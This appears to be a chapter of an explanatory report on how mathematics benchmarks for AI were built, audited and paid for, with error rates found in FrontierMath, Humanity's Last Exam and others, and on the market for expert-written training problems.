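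The variants were meant to be slightly easier than the main problem and to use the same central idea. One main problem, for example, concerns an algebraic structure called D₈, and one of its variants is the same question about another structure, E₇. The project used the variants to judge proposed solutions to the main problem without knowing its answer. It showed each solution to a model and measured how often the model could then solve the variants, on the theory that a correct solution should help it more than a wrong one. When gpt-oss-120B ranked solutions this way, its first choice was correct 76% of the time, compared with 67% when it simply graded them.

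ExpertMath's main problems seem to be nearly as hard for AI as Soohak's. Gemini-3-Pro solved 47% of them, GPT-5 36% and Claude Opus 4.5 7%, compared with 30%, 26% and 10% respectively on Soohak's Challenge set. A variant takes much less work to write than a new problem because the author has already done most of the thinking, so $219 is too low a figure for the price of an original problem. Even if the whole $600 paid for the main problem, that is a sixth of Nova-Math's advertised top price and about half the highest average price Soohak could have paid for its filtered Challenge problems.

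## 2025 to June 2026: audits find how many accepted problems were wrong

In 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI systems for searching scientific papers, tried one of its systems on the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Some of the reference answers looked wrong, so FutureHouse asked a team of specialists to check them. Over the next year, audits of this and other benchmarks gave buyers a much better idea of how many of the problems they had paid for were wrong.

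### Humanity's Last Exam

FutureHouse's specialists compared each answer and the contributor's reasoning with published research. They counted a question as faulty if peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted its answer. By this definition, 29% (±3.7 percentage points) of the text-only chemistry and biology questions were faulty. FutureHouse blamed the incentives the organisers had used to build the exam. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the audit combined human review with AI analysis, and FutureHouse released a smaller set of questions it had vetted.

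The organisers checked questions of this kind themselves and reported an error rate of 18%. The rate rose to 25% if one expert's objection was enough to count a question as faulty, a rule they considered close to FutureHouse's approach. Most of the gap between 18% and 29% therefore comes from how many experts have to object. FutureHouse's definition may also be too strict, because biologists often publish conflicting results, and one paper may support an answer that another contradicts. But even with an 18% error rate, a model that made no mistakes would score only about 82% on these questions.

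Neither figure applies to the mathematics questions. Auditing an original maths problem takes much longer because the auditor has to solve it instead of looking up the answer. Once it is solved, though, the answer depends less on expert opinion.

### Soohak and a collection of old contest problems

An outside group checked a random sample of Soohak problems for Son and colleagues and flagged about 5%. That is a good result if the checkers were thorough, but the rate may be higher among the hard problems. Two thirds of the problems are in Soohak-Mini, the easier set. If 2% of those were faulty, an overall rate of 5% would imply about 11% in the Challenge set.

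Soohak's two reviewers had already corrected 87 submissions. If all 87 ended up in the collection, they made up about 9% of the 930 problems from the main submission system. So the reviewers may have caught roughly two errors for every one they missed, which would be a better record than FrontierMath's reviewers had.

Problems collected from old contests have different faults. Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, revised Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 olympiad-level problems. A mathematician read every problem twice. The team edited 647 of them (15%) and labelled 247 as unsuitable for ordinary marking against a reference answer. Many of the faults came from copying. Some problems referred to a missing figure, and others asked for a proof but had a reference answer such as "Yes, proven". One asked for the smallest positive integer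 that did not appear in any problem at a particular contest. GPT-5 answered it correctly, although nobody could know the answer without the question papers.

The team did not check the reference answers systematically, but two mathematicians looked at 100 of the 338 cases in which two marking models disagreed about an answer from GPT-5. They found 11 wrong or incomplete reference answers and three badly posed problems. One problem asks for all pairs of positive integers (m, n) for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The reference answer lists (2, 1), (3, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 3), but (9, 2) also works, since 17 divides 85. GPT-5 had given the complete answer, but one of the markers, GPT-5 mini, marked it wrong because its instructions were to treat the reference answer as correct.

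If the other disagreements were similar, about 37 (0.9%) of the 4,181 problems left after setting aside the labelled ones had a wrong or incomplete reference answer. The true rate must be higher, since both markers could agree that a correct answer was wrong. Still, contest problems have a big advantage over commissioned ones, which only the author and a reviewer may have seen. Many contestants have tried each contest problem, and some will complain if the official answer is wrong.

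### FrontierMath's error rate rises from 5% to 42%

Epoch AI's published figures for errors in FrontierMath changed a great deal in nineteen months:

| Date | Basis of the figure | Share of problems with errors |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Second reviews of a random sample | About 5% |
| October 2025 | Known errors not yet corrected | 2% |
| October 2025 | Cautious assumption for a calculation | 10% |
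| May 2026 | AI-assisted review, before full human checks | About a third |
| June 2026 | Completed audit | 42% |

Both October figures come from Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), which also gives the error rate estimated at release as 7%, slightly above the 1 in 20 in the original announcement. Epoch counts a problem as erroneous if its statement has a fatal ambiguity, or if its reference answer or checking script has a fault.

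On 11 May 2026 a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page disclosed that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed that most of the flags were valid, and promised corrected scores after a thorough human review. OpenAI paid Epoch AI for an audit of FrontierMath's data that year, presumably this one. On 12 June Epoch AI released version 2, with these changes:

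| Part of FrontierMath | Problems before | Corrected | Removed | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% |

A third of 350 is about 117, so the final count of 147 is about 30 higher than the figure in the May notice, even though some of the original flags were probably false alarms.

Tier 4 problems were not much more accurate despite their much higher prices, and the difference between 38% and 43% could easily be chance. Faulty Tier 4 problems were also harder to repair. Epoch AI removed more than a third of them, compared with 4% of the faulty problems in Tiers 1–3. An easier problem may need only a clearer sentence or a new answer, while a mistake in a research-level argument can leave the author without an answer. At the reported $7,500 each, the seven removed problems would have cost $52,500.

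Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as "small but critical". *FrontierMath Was Supposed to Be the Wall*, a post by the blogger abvx, gives more detail. It lists lost signs, off-by-one answers, and correct ideas that authors had transferred wrongly into the checking code. It also says that GPT-5.5 reportedly found many of the errors, but gives no source for any of these claims.

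It does fit the errors that Epoch AI had corrected in January 2026. One Tier 4 problem had a faulty marking program, and five model configurations, including GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro, had actually solved it. Another Tier 4 problem and one of the public samples had faulty statements. Several models had been answering 281718171540 to the public sample, which was correct for the problem as printed but not for the one the author had meant to ask.

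FrontierMath problems were meant to have large, unguessable answers, and this format makes small slips more likely to produce a wrong answer. A twelve-digit answer is wrong if any digit is wrong. A sign error might not change the answer to a yes-or-no question, but it will almost always change a large number at the end of a long calculation.

### How much the errors had lowered the scores

The audit found no errors in 172 of the 300 problems in Tiers 1–3 (57%). If models could score only on those problems, even a perfect model would have scored 57%.

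Models may have come close to that limit without anyone noticing. In October 2025 Epoch AI pooled 127 runs of various models on the 290 unpublished problems. The models had solved 165 of them (also 57%) at least once and had never solved the other 125. Epoch AI picked ten of the unsolved problems at random and had GPT-5 try each one 100 more times, without success. After allowing 10% for errors, it concluded that about 20% of the benchmark was likely too hard for the models of the time.

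The audit later found 128 faulty problems in Tiers 1–3, almost the same as the number that had never been solved. Epoch AI has not published how many problems were in both groups. The overlap can't be complete, because models sometimes solve a faulty problem by guessing what it was meant to ask. But many of the problems that seemed too hard probably just had an incorrect recorded answer.

GPT-5.5 Pro's scores before and after the corrections are consistent with this. On the old version, the model scored 52% on Tiers 1–3 and 40% on Tier 4, according to Tech Jack Solutions, a consultancy. On version 2, it scored about 88% and 78%, according to a leaderboard quoted in *FrontierMath v2* (2026) by Digital Applied, another consultancy.

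The errors can explain the whole increase for Tiers 1–3. A score of 52% means the model solved about 151 of the 290 unpublished problems. Between 162 and 172 of the 290 were sound, depending on how many of the ten public problems were faulty. If the model scored only on sound problems, it solved between 88% and 93% of them, which is about the same as its score on version 2.

The corrections can't explain the model's whole improvement on Tier 4. It went from solving 19 of 48 problems to 32 of 41, an increase of 13, but Epoch AI had corrected only 12. At least one of the extra solutions must be to a problem that did not change, and there were probably several, since the model is unlikely to have solved every corrected problem. Digital Applied attributes most of a similar jump by the standard GPT-5.5, from about 35% to 72.5%, to the corrections. This is plausible, because removing seven faulty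 problems would by itself lift 35% to about 41%, and the model would then have to solve only about six of the 12 corrected problems for the corrections to account for more than half of the rise. A new run or different settings probably contributed too.

Epoch AI reports that all scores rose but the ranking of models stayed similar. This is expected, because a wrong reference answer penalises every model that solves the problem correctly. If 57% of problems are sound, models that can solve 60% and 90% of sound problems will score 34% and 51%. The order is right, but the 30-point lead shrinks to 17 points, and progress will seem to stall somewhere below 60%. The old version was therefore usable for comparing models but very misleading about how much mathematics they could do. GPT-5.4 Pro's score of 50% on Tiers 1–3, which Epoch AI announced as a record, was probably close to the highest score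 possible with correct answers.

When AI is used to find errors, a tired reviewer may too readily accept a model's answer over the reference answer, which would add the model's own mistakes to the benchmark. Early results on version 2 are reassuring. Anthropic's Fable 5 led with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. If many of GPT-5.5's mistakes had got into the reference answers, a rival company's model would have had to make the same mistakes to score so well.

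### Why the first estimate was so low

An unlucky sample can't explain a gap between 5% and 42%. If 42% of problems are faulty and reviewers catch every error, even a sample of 20 would contain at most one faulty problem (5%) only about once in 3,500 tries.

A drop in quality after Epoch AI sampled problems in 2024 probably doesn't explain the difference in error rates. FrontierMath had 180 problems in late November 2024. If 5% of them were faulty, that makes nine, and the other 138 faulty problems must have been among the 170 added later. That would put the error rate of the later problems at 81%, which is hard to believe, especially as Tier 4, the last part to be written, had a rate of 38%.

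The definition of an error did not become much looser either. Besiroglu and colleagues counted errors that needed correcting, while the May 2026 review counted fatal ones, if anything a narrower category. Even that review's figure of a third is nearly seven times the original estimate.

The likeliest explanation is that the second reviewers missed most of the errors:

errors found = errors present × share that reviewers catch

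Reviewers found errors in 5% of the problems, but 42% were faulty, so they caught about 12% of the faulty ones. They may have missed the rest because someone who reads a solution checks whether each step looks reasonable. To find a wrong sign in the middle of a long computation, a reviewer usually has to redo the computation, which might take a specialist days.

Besiroglu and colleagues reported the share of errors found as if it were the share present. A second independent review of each sampled problem would have made it possible to estimate the difference. Suppose two reviewers each find ten errors in the same set, but only two of the errors are on both lists. The second reviewer has then caught 20% of the first reviewer's errors. If the second reviewer caught the same share of all the errors, the set contains about 50. The true number is probably higher, because both reviewers tend to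 find the obvious errors.

AI could not have helped much to find errors in 2024, when the best model solved under 2% of the problems and its disagreement with a reference answer was no evidence that the answer was wrong. By 2026 a leading model could solve most of the sound problems, so its disagreement was a good reason to recheck the problem.

### How a model filter concentrates errors

Filtering out problems that models solve raises the error rate even if every contributor is careful. Suppose 50 of 1,000 submissions have a wrong reference answer, and the models solve 80% of the 950 sound problems. The filter rejects 760 of the sound problems and keeps 190. It also keeps all 50 faulty ones, because a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong. That leaves 240 problems, of which 50 (21%) are faulty.

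In general, if a share q of submissions have wrong reference answers and the models solve a share s of the sound ones, then

faulty share after the filter = q ÷ (q + (1 − q)(1 − s))

The filter reduces the number of sound problems but leaves the number of faulty ones unchanged. The ratio of faulty to sound problems becomes five times as high at s = 80% and twenty times as high at s = 95%. The table uses an assumed fault rate of 5% of submissions. The last column shows the result if reviewers then find and remove half of the faulty problems.

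| Sound problems that models solve | Faulty after the filter | Faulty after review as well |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 3% |
| 50% | 10% | 5% |
| 80% | 21% | 12% |
| 95% | 51% | 34% |

To bring the share of faulty problems back to the original 5%, reviewers must catch faulty problems at the same rate as models solve sound ones. If models solve half of the sound submissions, reviewers need to catch half of the faulty ones, but if models solve 95%, reviewers need to catch 95%, and they see only the problems that were hardest for the models. As models improve, the same filter therefore raises the share of faulty problems more each year, unless contributors' problems become harder at the same rate.

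The formula assumes that models never give the same wrong answer as the contributor. If they sometimes do, the filter removes some faulty problems, and the share of accepted problems that are wrong is a little lower. The formula also assumes that contributors don't react to the filter. In practice they revise problems until the models fail, and a revision that accidentally introduces an error passes the filter at once, which raises the share. The formula does not depend on whether errors are more common in hard problems.

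The figures for Humanity's Last Exam allow a rough test. About 13,000 of 70,000 attempts, or 19%, passed the filter. If every faulty attempt passed, the faulty share of the questions that passed is the faulty share of all attempts divided by 0.19. Only about 3% of attempts would then have had to be faulty to produce the 18% that the organisers found in their check, and about 5% to produce FutureHouse's 29%. This calculation ignores resubmissions, and it assumes that human reviewers rejected good and bad questions at the same rate and that chemistry and biology were typical. But it shows that the exam's contributors need not have been careless, because an ordinary rate of mistakes, followed by this filter and a review of three to five minutes, could produce what the auditors found.

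Soohak also used strict filters, though its reviewers caught some of the errors that the filters let through. The Leipzig filter was weaker.

FrontierMath does not fit this explanation well. The advertised terms for its early problems did not make payment depend on models failing, yet Tiers 1–3 had an error rate of 43%. The reported reward for Tier 4 problems did depend on it, but their error rate was no higher. Some problem writers may have tested their problems on models and dropped the ones that were too easy, which would also have filtered for problems that models failed. Even so, most of FrontierMath's errors probably came from the difficulty of the problems and weak review.

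Faulty problems also become more concentrated after release, with or without a filter at the start. As models solve more of the sound problems, faulty ones make up more of what is left. An organiser who replaces solved problems with ones that models still fail is filtering again, and should expect to add faulty problems. The unsolved problems are therefore the best place for an auditor to look for errors. Of Soohak's 340 Challenge problems, 124 went unsolved by every model that Son and colleagues tested. If 5% of the Challenge set is faulty and all the faulty problems are among those 124, about one in seven of the 124 is faulty.

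### What would have caught the errors

The most reliable check is for a second expert to solve the problem without seeing the answer. At $100 an hour and 20 hours a problem, this costs $2,000 a problem, twice the most that Epoch AI advertised for writing one in the early tiers, or $600,000 for 300 problems. A buyer who can't afford that could have a random sample solved instead. If Epoch AI had spent $40,000 to check 20 problems in 2024, it would almost certainly have discovered that its error rate was far above 5%. It would not have known which of the other problems were faulty, but it could have warned people about the scores.

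Paying reviewers more helps only if they use the time to redo the mathematics. A flat fee for each review rewards speed. An hourly rate removes that incentive, but the buyer then can't easily tell a thorough reviewer from a slow one. A bonus for each confirmed error gives reviewers a reason to look hard, and a lazy reviewer can't earn it.

Expert reviewers who read complete proofs don't need a reference answer, but they don't always reach a clear verdict. Howlett (2026) reported in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* that the best model in the second round of First Proof got "six or seven" of ten problems basically right.

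An error bounty pays outsiders for the same work, and the buyer pays only for results. The reward has to cover all the hours spent on problems that turn out to be correct:

reward needed = hours per problem × hourly rate ÷ chance that the problem is faulty

Someone who needs 20 hours to check a problem and wants to average $100 an hour would need a reward of $40,000 per error if 5% of problems are faulty, but only about $4,800 if 42% are. Besiroglu and colleagues promised larger bounties in the same announcement that put the error rate at 1 in 20, and anyone who believed that figure had little reason to start looking. Bounties are also less effective for a secret benchmark, because most of the people who could find the errors aren't allowed to see the problems.

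Another option is to pay contributors part of the price only after an audit, so that the contributor, who knows the problem best, bears some of the cost of a mistake. How well this works depends on how many errors the audit catches. For example, a buyer might withhold $500 of a $1,000 price, and five hours of rechecking might cut the chance of a wrong answer from 40% to 10%. If the audit catches 90% of errors, rechecking is worth 0.3 × 0.9 × $500, or $135, to the contributor, which is $27 an hour. If the audit catches only 12%, as FrontierMath's second reviews seem to have done, rechecking is worth $18, and the contributor would do better to start on the next problem. Contributors would also want a higher price if they had to wait for part of it, and the wait could be long. FrontierMath's audit appeared a year and a half after the benchmark.

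AI checking is now by far the cheapest method, and the only one that has led to the correction of more than a hundred research-level and advanced problems at once. But people still have to decide which flags are right, and the checking can leak the problems to the company that runs the model. It also works badly when the buyer has to decide whether to pay, because if a filter has just selected a problem that today's models can't solve, those models can't be relied on to check the answer.

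Requiring a proof in Lean avoids the need for a reference answer, but the Lean version of the problem may still differ from what the mathematician meant. Epoch AI assembled 68 unsolved problems in Lean, taking 50 from an existing Google project and having AI translate the other 18. It considered these statements fairly simple, and they passed an initial review, but it warned that its staff were not Lean experts and that errors might remain.

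## 2025 and 2026: companies pay the same experts for training problems

AI developers want hard problems with checkable answers for both testing and training models, and they often buy them through data companies that recruit the same kinds of mathematicians as the benchmarks do. A wrong reference answer makes a model lose a point when it is used in a test, and can teach the model to repeat the mistake when it is used in training.

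### One problem, two uses

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem several times and earns a reward whenever its answer matches the reference answer. Training then makes the rewarded attempts more likely. Surge AI's *Riemann-Bench* describes this method as a key driver of recent gains in mathematics. The method suits mathematics because a program can check the answers. In biology, by contrast, Palazzolo's *Will DeepSeek Hurt Scale AI's Business Model?* reports that OpenAI asked scores of PhDs for a written summary of laboratory methods, which a program can't simply match against a reference answer.

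Take FrontierMath's sample problem about counting the points on a curve over the field with 5¹⁸ elements. Suppose a model tries it eight times. Twice it applies Weil's theorem and gets the correct thirteen-digit answer. Six times it extends the pattern from the small cases and answers 5¹⁸ + 1. In a test, the model scores 25% and stays as it was. In training, one common method calculates for each attempt

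adjustment = reward − average reward of all eight attempts

Each attempt gets a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, so the average over the eight attempts is 0.25. Subtracting that average gives the two correct attempts +0.75 each, which makes the model more likely to use Weil's theorem, and gives the six wrong ones −0.25 each.

After enough training, the model may solve the problem every time, either because it has learned when to apply Weil's theorem or because it has memorized the thirteen-digit answer. The developer needs a new problem to find out which. A developer can, however, test a model on a problem first and train on it later.

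If the problem's author had also trusted the pattern, the reference answer would be 5¹⁸ + 1. The six wrong attempts would then get +0.25 each and the two correct ones −0.75 each, and the model would learn to guess from small cases.

Benchmarks and training also need problems of different difficulty. If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the average, so every adjustment is 0 and the model learns nothing. The most useful training problems are those the model solves only some of the time, which a strict model filter tends to reject. A problem too easy for Soohak's Challenge set could be more useful for training a similar model than one that was included.

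A developer can lose track of what it has trained on. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it wrongly stated that it had trained the model only on the public training problems of ARC-AGI-1, a test of abstract reasoning. It had also used the public test problems. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the model corrects the statement and replaces a chart of public test scores with scores on a semi-private set that the company had not trained on. When Anthropic later tested Claude Opus 5 on one mathematics benchmark, it used only the 49 problems in the benchmark's June 2026 release because they were too new to be in the training data.

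### What data companies pay mathematicians

The best-documented data company is Mercor, which recruits experts in many fields and whose customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Fortune (2026) reported that Mercor says it pays experts an average of $86 an hour and about $2 million a day in total. If both figures are right, it buys about 23,000 hours of expert work a day, though only some of that is mathematics.

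The table shows advertised pay for mathematicians. The figures come from DataAnnotation's website, a Labelbox recruiting email that the mathematician John Baez posted online, and Mercor's job adverts, including *Applied Mathematics Benchmark Specialist* and *Mathematics Domain Expert*.

| Company | Work | Advertised pay |
|---|---|---|
| DataAnnotation | Mathematics projects | From $40 an hour |
| Mercor | Writing or checking multiple-choice benchmark questions | $61–$77 an hour |
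| Mercor | Writing problems about diagrams and figures, with solutions | From $72 an hour |
| Labelbox | Part-time work for people with mathematics PhDs | Up to $150 an hour |
| Mercor | Senior mathematicians who write problems, solutions and benchmarks | $180,000–$280,000 a year |
| Mercor | "Accomplished mathematicians", part-time | Up to $400,000 a year |

Over a full-time year of 2,080 hours, $180,000 to $280,000 works out to $87 to $135 an hour. But both annual figures are for part-time work by independent contractors, and Mercor's terms allow it to shorten a project or end it early, so the annual sum is probably better read as an hourly rate.

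Mathematicians' actual pay and Scale AI's rates for mathematics problems are mostly undocumented. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, which tracks job boards, found on 4 December 2026 that the highest-paying platform typically advertised 4.35 times as much as the lowest-paying one for the same kind of work, so comparing platforms seems worthwhile.

At $72 an hour, a problem that takes 20 hours costs the buyer $1,440, which is more than the top price for an early FrontierMath problem. The buyer pays this even if the problem turns out to be useless, and so has a reason to monitor contractors and favour fast ones. Mercor uses throughput as one criterion for promotion on the diagram project.

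Some training work still leaves contributors with the risk of working unpaid. Reboot's *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, an essay by someone who trains models on expert-written problems, describes an arrangement in which contributors earn nothing if the model solves a question quickly. They can spend an hour looking for one it can't solve and not get paid. The essay also says that, to gain a few percentage points on reasoning benchmarks, AI companies will pay more than 100 times the $50 an hour that Mercor and Surge AI advertise. This is one insider's estimate, and no published contract confirms it.

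Contributors under this kind of pressure may choose problems that can't be used to reward a model. In *My recent experiences training an AI math program* (2024), an anonymous blogger describes being told to find problems that the AI would get wrong. The AI easily solved many algebra problems of medium difficulty. The blogger finally got an error with the Collatz conjecture, which concerns what happens if you repeatedly halve even numbers and replace each odd number n with 3n + 1. Nobody had proved the conjecture by 2024, so there was no known solution to check the model's reasoning against.

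### Unnamed clients and a data breach

A mathematician who answers one of these adverts often can't tell which developer will get the work. Mercor's adverts mention "partner labs" or "a leading AI laboratory". Labelbox's email to Baez named Google and Meta, but only as examples of companies it worked with. Mathematicians who take these jobs know that the customer is an AI developer, which many of FrontierMath's contributors did not. But they can't avoid working for a particular developer they object to.

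The intended use can be just as vague. One Mercor advert asks for problems "used to train and evaluate frontier AI models". The same contributor may therefore write both test and training problems, perhaps without knowing which is which. Whether Mercor keeps the two apart after delivery is undocumented.

Developers keep such datasets secret because they are a core ingredient of a good model, as WIRED explained in *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After Data Breach Puts AI Industry Secrets at Risk* (2026). The breach at Mercor began when hackers planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a widely used program for connecting software to AI services. Mercor confirmed that it was one of thousands of companies affected. According to Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, the extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of Mercor's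 data, including source code and database records. There were also unconfirmed reports that customers' datasets had leaked. Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely after the breach.

Nobody has publicly established whether the hackers got any mathematics problems. If they did, any training problems would still be useful to the customer, although its competitors might have them too. Any test problems would be unreliable for evaluating models whose developers might have obtained them.

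Within weeks, contractors had filed at least seven class-action lawsuits, Bindley (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal. A machine-written summary in the OECD's incident database, *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026), lists biometric data and screenshots of contractors' computers among the exposed material. The plaintiffs also allege that Mercor monitored them improperly. Paying per problem largely avoids this risk of hourly work, because a buyer who pays only for the finished problem doesn't need to watch anyone write it.

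### Riemann-Bench: a private test from a seller of training data

Surge AI sells training data to AI developers and also publishes scores for their models. For Riemann-Bench, it collected 25 problems from Ivy League professors, graduate students and former IMO medallists with PhDs. It asked for problems from their own research, which often took them weeks to solve. It has not published their names or pay.

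The checking was much more thorough than at the benchmarks with high error rates. Two experts had to solve each problem without seeing the author's solution. An expert estimated that one problem, which involves counting the algebraic structures that satisfy three conditions, would take 40 to 50 hours. At $100 an hour, two solvers would cost about $9,000, more than the reported $7,500 reward for writing a FrontierMath Tier 4 problem. If the other problems took as long, checking all 25 would cost about $225,000. Surge AI has not disclosed how many problems failed the check.

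Even after these checks, Anthropic found and corrected "minor issues in the reference answers and grading" when it tested Claude Opus 5 on Riemann-Bench. Anthropic did not say how many problems were affected.

Surge AI's paper describes the problems as strictly private and says developers can submit models through a controlled evaluation service. But Anthropic could hardly have corrected the reference answers without seeing them, so "private" evidently does not mean hidden from every developer. There is no evidence that Anthropic trained on the answers, but the terms it accepted are not public.

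The published scores have changed a great deal:

| Model | Score in the paper | Score on the current leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 2% | 37.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 27.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 4% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2% | 11.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 3% | 8% |

The paper describes the tests as free of artificial limits. Surge AI later explained on its blog that it had originally stopped models after an hour, but had since removed the limit and retested them at times when their performance was more stable. GPT-5.2 went from joint last in this group to first, so the old set-up had distorted the ranking as well as the scores. On another page, Surge AI says that every leading model scored "below 40% when first released", but doesn't mention the original scores of under 10%.

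Every score on the *Riemann-Bench* leaderboard is a multiple of 0.8%, as five attempts at each of 25 problems would produce, although the paper reports 100 attempts per problem. If there were five attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol's lead over GPT-6 Astra, 74.4% to 72%, would be three correct answers out of 125.

Outsiders can read about one sample problem and compare Surge AI's scores with those that developers publish. They can't check the other problems, the answers or the authors' credentials. This matters more than it would at an independent institute, because Surge AI has something to gain from the results. A low score suggests to a developer that its model needs more expert training data, and Surge AI invites developers to commission benchmarks of their own.

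A model could also gain an advantage without anyone leaking a problem. Surge AI says the contributors to Riemann-Bench spend much of their time training AI. If they write training problems in the same specialities as their benchmark problems, a developer that buys the training problems is training its model on work by the people who wrote the test. Comparing the scores of Surge AI's customers with those of other developers might reveal this advantage, but developers' purchases are not public.

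### Collecting training problems from published papers

Training problems don't always need a paid author. *ResearchMath-14K* (Son, Yi and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to collect 14,056 problems from research papers, workshop notes and lists of open questions. One agent read each document and extracted the unsolved problems. Another added missing definitions, then searched later papers to check whether anyone had solved them. The agents skipped documents behind a paywall or under a restrictive licence.

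People checked only a small sample. Four mathematics PhD students chose problems they knew enough about and wrote 138 reviews at $26 each, or $3,588 in total. That is about 26 cents for each problem in the collection. Commissioning the same number of problems at Epoch AI's lowest advertised price of $300 would have cost $4.2 million. In 83% of the reviews, the problem got top marks for clarity and completeness, and only five reviews reported a specific defect that could mislead a specialist. But the reviewers judged whether the problem made sense, which is far quicker than confirming an answer.

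The agents labelled only 8% of the problems as solved. The reward method from the curve example would not work for the rest, because they have no known answer to check against. The team instead had two existing models write attempts at the problems and trained smaller models to imitate those attempts. Two AI judges considered only about 4% of a sample of the attempts correct.

The training still raised scores on graduate and research-level benchmarks by an average of 2.1 percentage points, while training on two existing collections changed them by 0.0 and −0.5 points. The gain is small, and on some tests it is within the normal variation between runs. For example, one model went from 4.1% to 5.0% on Soohak's Challenge problems, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points after training. The team suggests that even failed attempts expose a model to ideas that are rare in contest problems.

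If that is also true for stronger models, developers may need fewer commissioned problems for this kind of training. They would still need people to write problems with reliable answers, both to reward models during training and to test them.

### Why mathematicians accept or refuse

Recruiters emphasise money and flexible hours. Surge AI reports that its Riemann-Bench contributors are also motivated by the belief that only better AI will allow the deepest conjectures in their fields to be settled in their lifetimes. This is a company's account of unnamed people who had already agreed to contribute, so it does not show what mathematicians in general think.

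One reason to refuse the work is that it may help to replace the person doing it. Malone (2026), in *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs*, describes this worry about job security among the professions that Mercor and its competitors recruit from. A mathematician who refuses a contract loses the whole fee but does little to reduce that risk unless many others refuse too, because the developer can hire someone else.

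*We could starve AI*, an essay by a researcher in computational complexity, proposes that kind of collective refusal. It argues that AI would become much less useful for future research if researchers stopped "feeding" it, and it objects to companies exploiting and plagiarising academic work for profit. Turning down paid contracts would not be enough, since ResearchMath-14K came from documents that mathematicians had already made public. Mathematicians would also have to stop publishing openly, which would hurt their colleagues and their own careers long before it hurt a developer.

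Others want mathematicians to settle the terms together. Collas (2026), whose notes on mathematics and AI draw partly on conversations with private companies, thinks working mathematicians have a duty to speak publicly about the subject, and concludes that "the decision is ours". The adverts currently leave out much of what a mathematician needs to know before accepting a contract, including the client's name and whether the problems will train a model or test one.

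## 2026: payment moves from problems with known answers to unsolved problems

When the Leipzig workshop ended on 13 May 2026, 41 of its 100 research-level questions had not been solved by any AI model. By 2 June, only two remained unsolved. The 49 mathematicians who wrote the questions were unpaid, but problems that had cost organisations thousands of dollars each were also losing their value.

### From 41 unsolved questions to one

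Stump and colleagues tested all 100 questions four times. The last column shows the number of questions that no model had solved in that test or an earlier one.

| Date in 2026 | Model set-ups tested | Attempts per question | Solved by the best model | Still unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 May | 10 | 1 | 44 | 41 |
| 22 May | 3 | 20 | 75 | 16 |
| 2 June | 2 | 3 | 88 | 2 |
| 28 September | 9 | 1 | 91 | 1 |

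Most of the change came within three weeks, before the next generation of models appeared. The testers allowed more attempts, and in the June test they used versions with longer reasoning time, one of which could search the web and run code. Filtering questions by giving a model one attempt without tools can therefore make them look much harder than they are. At Nova-Math's top price of $3,623, the 41 unsolved questions would have cost about $149,000, and models would have solved 39 of them by 2 June.

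Extra attempts can also make up for a weaker model. Four of the questions went unsolved in September, but weaker models had solved two of them in May, when they had 20 attempts at each question.

Stump and colleagues conclude that exercises based on published research are no longer useful for testing the best models. They are still useful for testing weaker ones. Gemini 3.8 Flash, for example, solved only 41 in September.

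Unpaid authors made mistakes too. An AI-assisted review of the Leipzig questions flagged 16 possible errors. The authors then revised 12 questions, and the organisers removed three. The authors later corrected four more answers, and three of the corrected answers matched those GPT-5.5 Pro had given.

Tier 4 of FrontierMath, for which Epoch AI had reportedly offered $7,500 a problem, stayed hard for models only a little longer. By September, GPT-6 Astra could solve all but one of the unpublished problems. To write a harder problem with a known answer, a mathematician must now solve something the best models can't. Fewer people can do that, and it takes them longer, so each problem costs more and is useful for less time.

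Some organisers responded by asking models for full proofs, which mathematicians have to mark. Epoch AI began paying for unsolved problems.

### IMProofBench: authors who mark the answers for nothing

*IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025) is a private benchmark of 77 problems by 44 mathematicians. Each problem asks for a proof, and most also include smaller questions whose answers a program can check.

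One problem asks for a formula for the number of "stable graphs", a kind of labelled network, with three edges and a given genus g. The smaller questions ask for that number when g is 3, 8 and 10,000, and the answers are 9, 114 and 111,198,615,276. Grok 4 got the numbers right, but the problem's author gave it two points out of three because its formula contained a long sum that it should have simplified. A benchmark that checked only the numbers would have given it full marks. Across the benchmark, GPT-5.4 scored 75% on the smaller questions but fully solved only an estimated 49% of the main problems.

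Schmitt and colleagues mention no payment to authors or reviewers. The project received a $30,000 research gift from Google and free use of Google's and xAI's models. In informal surveys, contributors said they took part for easy access to leading models, out of curiosity about how AI would answer their questions, and for the chance to become a co-author. Authors can try a draft on GPT-5.5 up to 20 times a day through the project's website. Acceptance does not depend on whether the model fails, so authors have no reason to keep rewording a problem until it does.

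The project asks an expert to check that each problem is clear and its solution correct, which it estimates takes 10 to 30 minutes for most problems. That is longer than the three to five minutes allowed for Humanity's Last Exam, but far too short to redo a difficult argument. Marking the models' answers gives the author another chance to notice a mistake, because an answer that differs from the author's must include an explanation.

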